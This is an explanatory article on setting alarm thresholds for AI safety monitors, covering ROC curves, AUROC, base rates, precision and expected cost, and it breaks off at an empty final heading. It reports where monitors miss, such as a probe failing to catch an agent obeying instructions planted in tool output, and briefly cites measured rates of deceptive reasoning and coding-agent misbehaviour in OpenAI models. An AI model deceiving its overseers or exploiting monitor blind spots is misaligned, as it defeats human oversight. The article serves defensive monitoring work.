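# Choosing Alarm Thresholds for AI Safety Monitors

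## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

An AI safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for signs of harm, with higher scores for more suspicious items. When a score reaches a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system may then block a reply, halt an agent partway through a task, or send the conversation to a person for review. Whoever chooses the threshold faces a tradeoff, because lowering it catches more harm but also interrupts more people who were doing nothing wrong.

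Google now uses such monitors to check requests to its Gemini models for attempted cyber attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

### Three kinds of monitor

A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples, often after replacing its next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a class score. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the conversation and an instruction to judge it. A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes the watched model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text.

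Probes need little extra compute because they read activations that the monitored model already computes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language-model monitors of similar quality. A developer can therefore run many probes at once, and each needs a threshold. *GateWatch* (2026) stress-tests its design with 1,000 probes.

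Fine-tuned classifiers and probes produce a score directly. A prompted model outputs text, so getting a score from it takes an extra step. McKenzie and colleagues gave the model two continuations, one rating the conversation as high-stakes and the other as low-stakes, and converted their relative likelihoods into a score between 0 and 1. The prompted classifier that Kramár and colleagues tested returns only a verdict, so it has no threshold to adjust.

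### Four outcomes and two error rates

Suppose a developer has 10,200 past conversations, of which reviewers have labelled 10,000 harmless and 200 harmful. The monitor gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Every later stage of the argument uses this invented example. A calibration set is a collection of labelled items used to compute a threshold.

With the threshold at 0.90, every conversation falls into one of four boxes:

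| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (200) | 110 true alarms | 90 misses |
| Harmless (10,000) | 10 false alarms | 9,990 correct silences |

Two rates summarise the table, each calculated from a single row. The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that raise an alarm (110 / 200, or 55%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise one (10 / 10,000, or 0.1%). Some authors instead report the miss rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Precision, the share of alarms that are raised by harmful items, uses both rows, so it depends on how rare harmful items are in deployment.

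In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prompted 22 language models to judge 1,505 pairs of responses, one misbehaving and one benign in each pair, and found a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms. Those monitors answered yes or no, so each has only one pair of rates under a given prompt, and the trade-off appears only when one compares models. If a monitor outputs a score instead, varying the threshold shows the trade-off within that single monitor, and the ROC curve plots it.

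### Building the curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. Flach (2007), in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, gives a method for drawing the curve that needs only a sorted list.

1. Sort the conversations from the highest score to the lowest. Start with the threshold above all of them. Nothing raises an alarm, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero.
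2. Lower the threshold until it takes in the next conversation. If that conversation is harmful, move up by one part in 200, which is half a percentage point of detection. If it is harmless, move right by one part in 10,000, or 0.01 of a percentage point.
3. If several conversations share a score, no threshold can separate them. Take them all in together and draw a single line to the new point, which will be a diagonal when the group contains both classes.
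4. Carry on to the end of the list. By then everything raises an alarm, and the curve has reached the top right corner, where both rates are 100%.

The invented monitor gives scores of 0.95 or more to 90 harmful conversations and 5 harmless ones, so at that threshold the curve is at 45% detection and a 0.05% false-positive rate. A labelled ROC curve has "0.95" written beside this point and the matching threshold beside each of the others. Without the labels, an engineer can see that 55% detection is possible at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but not which threshold to enter in the software to get it.

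| Threshold | False alarms (of 10,000) | Detections (of 200) | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 90 | 0.05% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 110 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 50 | 140 | 0.5% | 70% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 156 | 1% | 78% |
| 0.50 | 500 | 180 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 1,500 | 192 | 15% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 4,000 | 198 | 40% | 99% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that a threshold produces. As the threshold is lowered, the number of false alarms added for each extra harmful conversation caught rises steeply. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 catches 20 more harmful conversations and adds 5 false alarms, while lowering it from 0.30 to 0.10 catches 6 more and adds 2,500 false alarms.

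In the table, an alarm means a score at or above the threshold, whereas Kramár and colleagues define it as a score strictly above the threshold. The definitions differ only for items exactly on the threshold, but there can be many of these when scores come in coarse steps. The number of harmless items also matters, because the curve moves right one harmless item at a time. With fewer than 100 harmless items, a single false alarm puts the false alarm rate above 1%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports "n/a" instead of a detection rate at 1% for evaluation sets that small. Measuring a rate of 0.1% takes at least 1,000 harmless items, and even with 10,000, the false alarm rate in the 0.90 row is based on only ten conversations.

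The ROC curve comes from Second World War radar engineering. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) stated the underlying problem in general form, with an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the resulting signal detection theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where John Swets and others extended it to human perception. Swets later helped bring the theory into medical diagnosis, according to *John Swets*, an award profile from the Association for Psychological Science.

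### What the area under the curve leaves out

Researchers usually compress the curve into one number, the area under it, or AUROC. The area has a neat interpretation. Pick one harmful and one harmless item at random, and write S⁺ and S⁻ for their scores. Then

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

which is the chance that the harmful item outscores the harmless one, with ties counted half. To see why, look at the steps to the right. Each belongs to one harmless item, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of harmful items that outscore it. The area is the average of those heights. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Joining the rows of the table with straight lines gives the invented monitor about 0.974, so of the 2 million possible pairs it ranks roughly 1.95 million correctly.

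The AUROC is a good summary of how well a monitor ranks. It does not penalise a sound monitor for a badly placed threshold, which is much of its appeal for comparing classifiers. For the same reason, it cannot be used to choose the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) notes that an operator "does not deploy an AUROC". All seven rows of the table describe one monitor with one AUROC, yet the number of false alarms ranges from 5 to 4,000. Halving every score would leave the ranking and the AUROC of 0.974 unchanged, but a threshold of 0.90 would then never raise an alarm.

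AUROC can also mislead someone who is choosing between monitors. Imagine a rival to the invented monitor, tested on the same conversations:

| False alarms (of 10,000) | Detections, original monitor | Detections, rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 50 | 140 | 80 |
| 100 | 156 | 130 |
| 500 | 180 | 182 |
| 1,500 | 192 | 195 |
| 4,000 | 198 | 199 |

The rival's AUROC is also about 0.974, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it finds 10 harmful conversations, while the original finds 110. This difference barely affects the area, because false-positive rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the plot's width and can contribute at most 0.001. Over 60% of the original monitor's area lies beyond the table's last row, at false-positive rates above 40%, where few operators would run a monitor. Finding one to three more harmful conversations than the original at those high rates is enough to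 offset the rival's losses at low ones.

Real detectors show the same pattern. Much of the evidence comes from privacy research on membership inference attacks, which score how likely a record is to have been in a model's training data. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on the same image dataset both reach an AUROC of about 0.81, but one fails at low false-positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examines a simple attack that guesses membership correctly 60% of the time on a balanced set but identifies no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The paper contrasts it with a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The hypothetical attack has a lower AUROC, but it is the one that people in the training data should worry about.

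Safety monitors have shown similar gaps. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 across their test datasets, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves a safety detector's accuracy but can lower its recall at low false-positive rates.

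In the starkest case, Gao tested a probe that had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in the output of one of its tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the AUROC counts single attempts and the detection figure counts cases of up to ten attempts each. The test also fell two short of the 40 positive cases that Gao had required in advance. The result is therefore weak evidence about such probes in general, but it does show that a high AUROC guarantees very little at a strict threshold.

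AUROC and detection rate can move in opposite directions. In another of Gao's settings, where the monitor predicts refusals, training aimed at the low end of the curve cut AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% setting from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. That result was exploratory, and a version aimed at the 5% setting made detection worse.

AUROC is still useful here, and it often agrees with detection at a fixed false-positive rate on which monitor is better. The two measures agreed in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which compares probes built for the monitored model with probes transferred from other models. The detection rate showed more clearly how much performance dropped after transfer. At a 10% false-positive rate on one safety dataset, detection was 82.0% for the probe built for the model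 and 55.4% for the plain transfer.

### Seeing the left edge

The usual ROC plot is too coarse to show the region in dispute. On a plot 100 millimetres wide, false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1% take up a tenth of a millimetre, which is less than the thickness of the line. The original monitor and its rival would therefore look like the same curve.

A logarithmic horizontal axis gives each tenfold change the same width. An axis from 0.01% to 100% covers four such changes, so the stretch from 0.01% to 0.1% gets a quarter of the width, or 25 millimetres on the same sheet of paper. The gap between 110 detections and 10 is then easy to see. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so the plot omits any part of the curve with no false alarms. The natural place to start the axis is the rate for a single false alarm, here 0.01%. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve on logarithmic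 axes, along with the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate such as 0.1%. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) also calls the logarithmic plot the best way to compare attacks.

Even with a better plot, the operator must still choose among the seven thresholds in the table, and the curve alone doesn't determine which to use. The operator may know how bad a false alarm is and how bad a miss is. Alternatively, there may be a limit on false alarms or a minimum detection rate. If the limit on false alarms is 0.1%, the lowest threshold in the table that meets it is 0.90. If the monitor must catch 90% of harmful conversations, the highest threshold that works is 0.50. A requirement of this sort is called the target operating point, and the same monitor can end up at very different thresholds depending on which requirement its operator is given.

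## How the base rate sets the number of false alarms

About 2% of the conversations in the invented labelled set are harmful. The share in live traffic is usually far lower, because developers deliberately collect harmful examples for test sets. Suppose the monitor runs on a service that handles one million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. The base rate, the share of items in deployment that are harmful, is then 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

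At a threshold of 0.70, the monitor detects 78% of harmful conversations, or 78 a day. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 10,000 a day. A reviewer who opens an alarm at random therefore has a 0.8% chance of finding harm. On the labelled set, the same threshold produced 156 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 61%. The monitor's error rates are the same in both cases, so the difference in precision comes entirely from the proportion of conversations that are harmful.

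### Bayes' rule for alarms

Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. A share πd of all items are harmful and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − π)f are harmless and raise one anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the total:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given harm into the chance of harm given an alarm. At a threshold of 0.90, πd is 0.0001 × 0.55 = 0.000055 and (1 − π)f is 0.9999 × 0.001 = 0.0009999. Precision is therefore 5.2%, with 55 true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones.

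The same rule is easier to use in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate:

odds of harm after an alarm = π/(1 − π) × d/f.

At a threshold of 0.90, the ratio d/f is 550, so the odds that an alarm is correct are 550 to 9,999, or about 1 to 18. At 0.70, the ratio is only 78 and the odds are about 1 to 128. On the labelled set, the odds of harm before an alarm are 1 to 50, and multiplying them by 550 gives 11 to 1. Because the odds after an alarm are d/f multiplied by the odds of harm in the traffic, they fall tenfold if harm becomes ten times rarer.

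| Threshold | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision in deployment | Precision on the labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 | 500 | 8.3% | 95% |
| 0.90 | 55 | 1,000 | 5.2% | 92% |
| 0.80 | 70 | 5,000 | 1.4% | 74% |
| 0.70 | 78 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 61% |
| 0.50 | 90 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 26% |
| 0.30 | 96 | 150,000 | 0.06% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 99 | 400,000 | 0.02% | 5% |

Even the strictest threshold in the table gives eleven false alarms for every true one. Whether an operator can accept this ratio depends on how each alarm is handled. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, the daily alarms take about 35 hours to review at a threshold of 0.90, which a team of five could manage, and about 336 hours at 0.70.

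An operator may want to work backwards from a precision to the false-positive rate that would deliver it. Rearranging the odds formula for a desired precision p gives

f = d × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p.

The last factor is 1 when half of all alarms are real. With a detection rate of 55%, the false-positive rate must then be about 0.0055%, or 55 false alarms among 999,900 harmless conversations. That is about one-eighteenth of the 0.1% at which the invented monitor detects 55%. The labelled set is too small to confirm such a low rate, because a monitor with that rate would raise about half a false alarm on average among 10,000 harmless conversations.

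Improving detection raises precision much less than lowering the false-positive rate does. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% while leaving detection at 55% would raise precision to 35%.

### Why the ROC curve does not show the problem

Each axis of the ROC curve is a rate calculated within a single class, so if the number of harmless conversations doubles, the number of false alarms doubles but the false-positive rate stays the same. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) describes the curve as a complete summary in quantities that do not vary with the base rate, but notes the drawback that it shows little about predictive values such as precision. Even a false-positive rate of 10% can be too high when the classes are extremely imbalanced, so *Benchmark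 of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) uses a partial ROC curve, which covers only the false-positive rates that someone might accept.

A precision-recall curve plots precision (vertical axis) against the detection rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. Precision is calculated from both classes, so the curve moves when the base rate changes. A monitor that scores at random has precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, so its curve is a flat line at 2% on the labelled set and 0.01% in deployment. A published precision-recall curve is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

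Researchers often summarise the precision-recall curve, like the ROC curve, by the area under it, which is the average precision over all detection rates. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that the two areas rank a pair of monitors the same way if one monitor's ROC curve lies on or above the other's everywhere, but may rank them differently if the curves cross. The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to performance at low false-positive rates.

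The curves of the hypothetical monitor and its rival cross in this way. At the threshold that gives ten false alarms on the labelled set, the hypothetical monitor's precision is 92% and the rival's is 50%. On live traffic, precision falls to 5.2% for the hypothetical monitor and 0.5% for the rival.

To set a threshold, the operator needs the precision at that threshold and at the base rate of the live traffic, and can calculate it from any labelled set that has enough items of each class. The debate over which area under a curve to report therefore matters little for this purpose. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common advice to prefer the precision-recall area whenever the harmful class is rare. It accepts that precision-recall curves may suit the aims of a deployment better, but denies that the area under them is the better measure in every case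 of imbalance. The AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at any class balance, and someone who cares about recall should measure recall. *Resolving power* adds the objection that a precision-recall curve drawn from a small and heavily imbalanced sample is an imprecise estimate of the true one.

The calculation weights each labelled item by the number of live items it represents. The 200 labelled harmful conversations represent 100 a day, so each counts as half a conversation. The 10,000 harmless ones represent 999,900 a day, so each counts as about 100. At a threshold of 0.90, the 110 true alarms in the labelled set therefore correspond to 55 a day in live use, and the 10 false alarms correspond to about 1,000.

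Reweighting matters most for balanced test sets, which inflate precision the most. The response pairs in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, for example, are half misbehaving and half benign, so precision computed on them would apply to traffic that is half harmful. If a share q of the test set is harmful, each harmful item gets the weight π/q and each harmless item gets (1 − π)/(1 − q). On a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the invented monitor at 0.70 would raise 780 true alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 98.7%. The weights, 0.0002 and 1.9998, turn those counts into 0.156 and 20, so the precision is again 0.8%.

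Reweighting corrects only the mix of classes. It assumes that live conversations in each class have the same distribution of scores as the labelled ones. It also adds no data, so one more false alarm in the labelled set at a threshold of 0.90 would still add 100 false alarms a day to the forecast.

### Intruders and spies

Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how well software can detect intruders in a network. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance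 of being ill.

For intrusion detection, he imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines produce a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack, a base rate of 0.002%. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision would fall only eight points, to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce precision to about 2%, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 100,000.

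The longer version of the argument, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares that requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. A few came close to the requirement, including the best entrant in an evaluation run for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson gave that result little weight because the test used simulated traffic, and he suspected that the harmless traffic varied too little to trigger false alarms.

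His inputs were less certain than his algebra. He called the probabilities subjective and admitted that he had partly avoided the question of what to count as one event. He also knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, he thought most people would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. These uncertainties don't affect the central result, which depends only on intrusions being rare.

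Later researchers looked for ways to operate despite low precision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models a firm that waits before acting on an alarm, and derives the best waiting time. The optimal policy is hard to implement, so the paper also tests a simplified one, which outperformed several commonly used rules in simulation.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains an example closer to the problem of choosing a threshold, because only the cut-off changes. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signals while an examiner asks questions. In the example, a test with an AUROC of 0.90 is used to screen 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies.

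| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test (of 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | 1,598 | 39 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict threshold gives ten times the precision but misses eight spies. Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure when one class is this rare. The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a rule that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly while catching no spies.

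The National Research Council judged both thresholds unacceptable and concluded that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees. The example also assumes a more accurate test than the evidence supports. The Council found a median AUROC of 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets, and it thought that laboratory studies overstate how well the test works in practice.

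### What counts as one item

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing the unit it applies to. Axelsson's example has a million records a day, which he groups in tens to make 100,000 events. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 100 false alarms a day if it applies to events and 1,000 if it applies to records.

AI monitors raise the same question, because a developer can score single messages, an agent's individual steps or whole conversations. Take a monitor that checks each step and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step. A harmless conversation of 50 steps gets through without an alarm only if all 50 steps do. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

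1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 = 4.9%.

On a million such conversations a day, the monitor would interrupt about 49,000 instead of 1,000. To get back to 0.1% per conversation, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.002% per step, or one in 50,000.

The steps in a real conversation are not independent. A conversation about malware research will probably score high at many steps, while one about gardening will probably score low throughout. When the same number of false alarms is concentrated in fewer conversations, the rate per conversation falls. It can be anywhere from 0.1%, if every conversation with a false alarm has one at every step, to 5%, if no conversation has more than one. Running the monitor over whole harmless conversations and counting how many raise any alarm is the reliable way to measure this rate.

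Detection also compounds across steps. If a harmful plan takes three steps and the monitor has an independent 55% chance of catching each, it has a 91% chance of catching at least one. If only one step is harmful, the monitor has only one chance to catch it, and the other steps only add chances for a false alarm. An operator comparing a step-level monitor with a conversation-level one should therefore convert both error rates and the base rate to the same unit.

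### Estimating the base rate from alarms

The precision formula needs a base rate, which the operator seldom knows. What the operator always has is a count of alarms on live traffic, and that takes no labelling. The alarm rate a combines true and false alarms:

a = πd + (1 − π)f = f + π(d − f).

At a threshold of 0.90, the invented service has an alarm rate of 0.1055%, or 1,055 alarms a day. It would still have 1,000 a day if every conversation were harmless. When harm is this rare, the alarm rate mostly reflects the false-positive rate on live traffic. The alarm rate also limits how high the base rate can be. If the monitor detects 55% of harmful conversations, there can be at most 1,918 of them a day, or 0.19% of all conversations, even if every alarm is real.

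An unexpected alarm rate shows that something is wrong, but the rate alone is not enough to identify the cause. For example, if the service had 3,000 alarms a day, the base rate might be 0.36%, or live harmless conversations might score higher than the labelled ones did.

Alarm counts can also include harmless events. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, a rate of 0.01% or less. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the monitor detected spontaneous misbehaviour at a lower rate. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence about its miss rate, but only for misbehaviour that employees would notice.

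Epidemiologists correct an observed rate of positive tests with the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which solves the equation above for the base rate:

estimated π = (a − f) / (d − f).

With an alarm rate a = 0.10549%, a false-positive rate f = 0.1% and a detection rate d = 55%, the estimated base rate is (a − f)/(d − f) = 0.00549%/54.9% = 0.01%. This is exactly right because the calculation used the true false-positive rate, which no operator knows.

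The labelled set gives only an estimate of f, based on ten false alarms among 10,000 harmless conversations. The 95% confidence interval for f is 0.048% to 0.184%. The formula gives a base rate of 0.105%, or about 1,050 harmful conversations a day, with the low value, and −0.143%, or about −1,400 a day, with the high value. The true figure is 100 a day, so the range is too wide for the estimate to be of any use.

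The formula is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. True alarms make up 0.0055% of all traffic, so an error of 0.0055 percentage points in f is enough to double the estimated base rate or reduce it to zero. The developer would need about five million labelled harmless conversations to estimate the base rate to within 50% of its true value.

Reviewing the alarms by hand takes far less work. If reviewers read all 1,055 of a day's alarms and confirm 55, the estimated number of harmful conversations doesn't depend on the false-positive rate. It is 55 divided by the detection rate of 55%, or 100. The detection rate comes from 200 labelled cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 62%, but across that range the estimate only varies from 89 to 115. Chance variation in the number of harmful conversations caught each day widens the range somewhat, but a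 week or two of reviews would reduce that effect.

Reviewed alarms don't show how many harmful conversations the monitor missed, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of the detection rate measured on the labelled set. Checking that rate on live traffic requires searching the conversations that raised no alarm. At a threshold of 0.90, only 45 of almost 999,000 such conversations are harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 4% chance of finding any. Reviewers would find harm more often by reading conversations that score just under the threshold. Each day, the invented monitor scores 15 harmful conversations and about 4,000 harmless ones between 0.80 and 0.90, so one in 268 is harmful.

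### Base rates that developers have published

AI developers began publishing such figures in 2025. The most discussed come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
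| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Here too, the unit matters, with a sevenfold gap between users and messages in the first row. The two figures in the second row also use different definitions. The user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and estimated how common such cases were in live traffic. It calls the results its best current estimates and warns that small differences in method can change them significantly. In a footnote, it compares the problem to detecting rare diseases, as Axelsson did, and accepts that useful recall means tolerating some false positives. The announcement gives no error rates for the detection system. This matters most for the smallest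 figure, because a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no messages showed psychosis or mania.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It rated 0.076% of conversations severe for distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.

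Comparison with human labels only partly supports the method. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any of the measures, so the published rates may be somewhat low. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since the model could rate a conversation severe when people would call it moderate and still meet the standard. If one conversation in 5,000 were wrongly rated severe, those errors would account for about a quarter of the 0.076%.

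In the same data, the base rate varies by topic within one product. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. With the invented error rates for a threshold of 0.90, a monitor would have a precision of 98% at a base rate of 8% and 85% at 1%, a difference that a single precision figure for the whole service would hide.

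OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates, before the model's release, how often it will produce unwanted outputs. OpenAI took anonymised conversations from an earlier model's traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would be marked as potential harassment before any other safeguard acted. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. It found these by re-running the earlier model on its own traffic, which did not reproduce that model's live rates.

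OpenAI applied the same approach to its coding agents and rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The rate at level 3 was 0.01%, and no case reached level 4. Its monitor caught 97.6% of 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as level 3. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to imitate unforeseen misbehaviour, the monitor rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases as level 3. The 0.01% rate may therefore be accurate for familiar misbehaviour but leave out more than half of any new kind.

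OpenAI's figures for deceptive reasoning are unusual among published rates because they come with both the monitor's precision and its recall. According to AEI, a US think tank, the monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. Multiplying a flag rate by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of the true rate, which is 4.6% for o3.

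The monitor's 81% precision may not hold for GPT-5-thinking, because precision changes with the base rate when recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. If the 81% applies to o3's responses, the monitor's false-positive rate is about 0.96%. With that rate and the same recall, GPT-5-thinking's flag rate of 2.1% implies a base rate of 1.4% and a precision of 55%.

Excluding deceptive reasoning, the overall rates for distress, severe distortion and unwanted outputs range from 0.01% to 0.15%. These rates measure different things in different units, but they give a rough range that an operator might plan for. At a threshold of 0.90, the invented monitor would have a precision of 5% at a base rate of 0.01% and 45% at a base rate of 0.15%.

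## The case for minimising expected cost

Lowering the invented monitor's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 catches 15 more harmful conversations a day and adds about 4,000 false alarms, or about 267 for each extra catch. An operator choosing between these thresholds is in effect deciding whether one more catch is worth 267 false alarms, perhaps without realising it. The case for minimising expected cost is that every threshold implies some rate of exchange between misses and false alarms, so the operator should state the rate first and calculate the threshold from it. Colleagues can then debate the rate, which is a judgement about harm, rather than the threshold itself.

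Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, says that every statistical learning course introduces expected cost but that the machine learning literature rarely uses it. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls expected cost the most general and principled way to assess a system that outputs decisions.

### The slope rule

Write C_m for the cost of a miss and C_f for the cost of a false alarm, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. With base rate π, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the expected cost per conversation is

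cost = π(1 − d)C_m + (1 − π)f C_f.

Doubling both costs doubles the total at every threshold, so only their ratio affects which threshold is best. The ratio C_m/C_f is the number of false alarms that the operator would accept to avoid one miss. The table shows the invented service's total daily cost, measured in false alarms, for three values of this ratio.

| Threshold | Misses a day | False alarms a day | Cost at a price of 100 | Cost at a price of 1,000 | Cost at a price of 10,000 |
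|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.95 | 55 | 500 | 6,000 | 55,500 | 550,500 |
| 0.90 | 45 | 1,000 | **5,500** | 46,000 | 451,000 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 35,000 | 305,000 |
| 0.70 | 22 | 10,000 | 12,200 | **32,000** | 230,000 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 50,000 | 51,000 | 60,000 | **150,000** |
| 0.30 | 4 | 150,000 | 150,400 | 154,000 | 190,000 |
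| 0.10 | 1 | 400,000 | 400,100 | 401,000 | 410,000 |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a threshold of 0.90 minimises expected cost. The best threshold falls to 0.70 if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and to 0.50 if it is as bad as 10,000.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to read the same answer off the ROC curve. Suppose that lowering the threshold a little raises the detection rate by Δd and the false-positive rate by Δf. The change saves πΔd C_m in misses and adds (1 − π)Δf C_f in false alarms, so it is worth making as long as

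Δd/Δf > (1 − π)/π × C_f/C_m.

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve starts steep and flattens out, so the operator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right. Provost and Fawcett call a straight line with that slope an iso-performance line, because all points on it have the same expected cost. To find the best operating point, the operator can slide such a line towards the top left corner until it only just touches the curve.

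At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the factor (1 − π)/π is 9,999. The critical slope is therefore about 10 if a miss is treated as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 100 if it is treated as 100 times as bad.

| Threshold lowered | Extra detections a day | Extra false alarms a day | Slope of the curve | False alarms per extra detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.90 | 10 | 500 | 200 | 50 |
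| 0.90 to 0.80 | 15 | 4,000 | 37.5 | 267 |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 8 | 5,000 | 16 | 625 |
| 0.70 to 0.50 | 12 | 40,000 | 3 | 3,333 |
| 0.50 to 0.30 | 6 | 100,000 | 0.6 | 16,667 |
| 0.30 to 0.10 | 3 | 250,000 | 0.12 | 83,333 |

An operator can use the last column without any algebra by going down the table and accepting every step whose false-alarm figure is below the operator's stated limit. With a limit of 1,000, the operator would accept the step to 0.70 (625) but not the step to 0.50 (3,333). The limit need not be precise, since 0.70 is the best row for any limit between 625 and 3,333.

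### Dents in the curve

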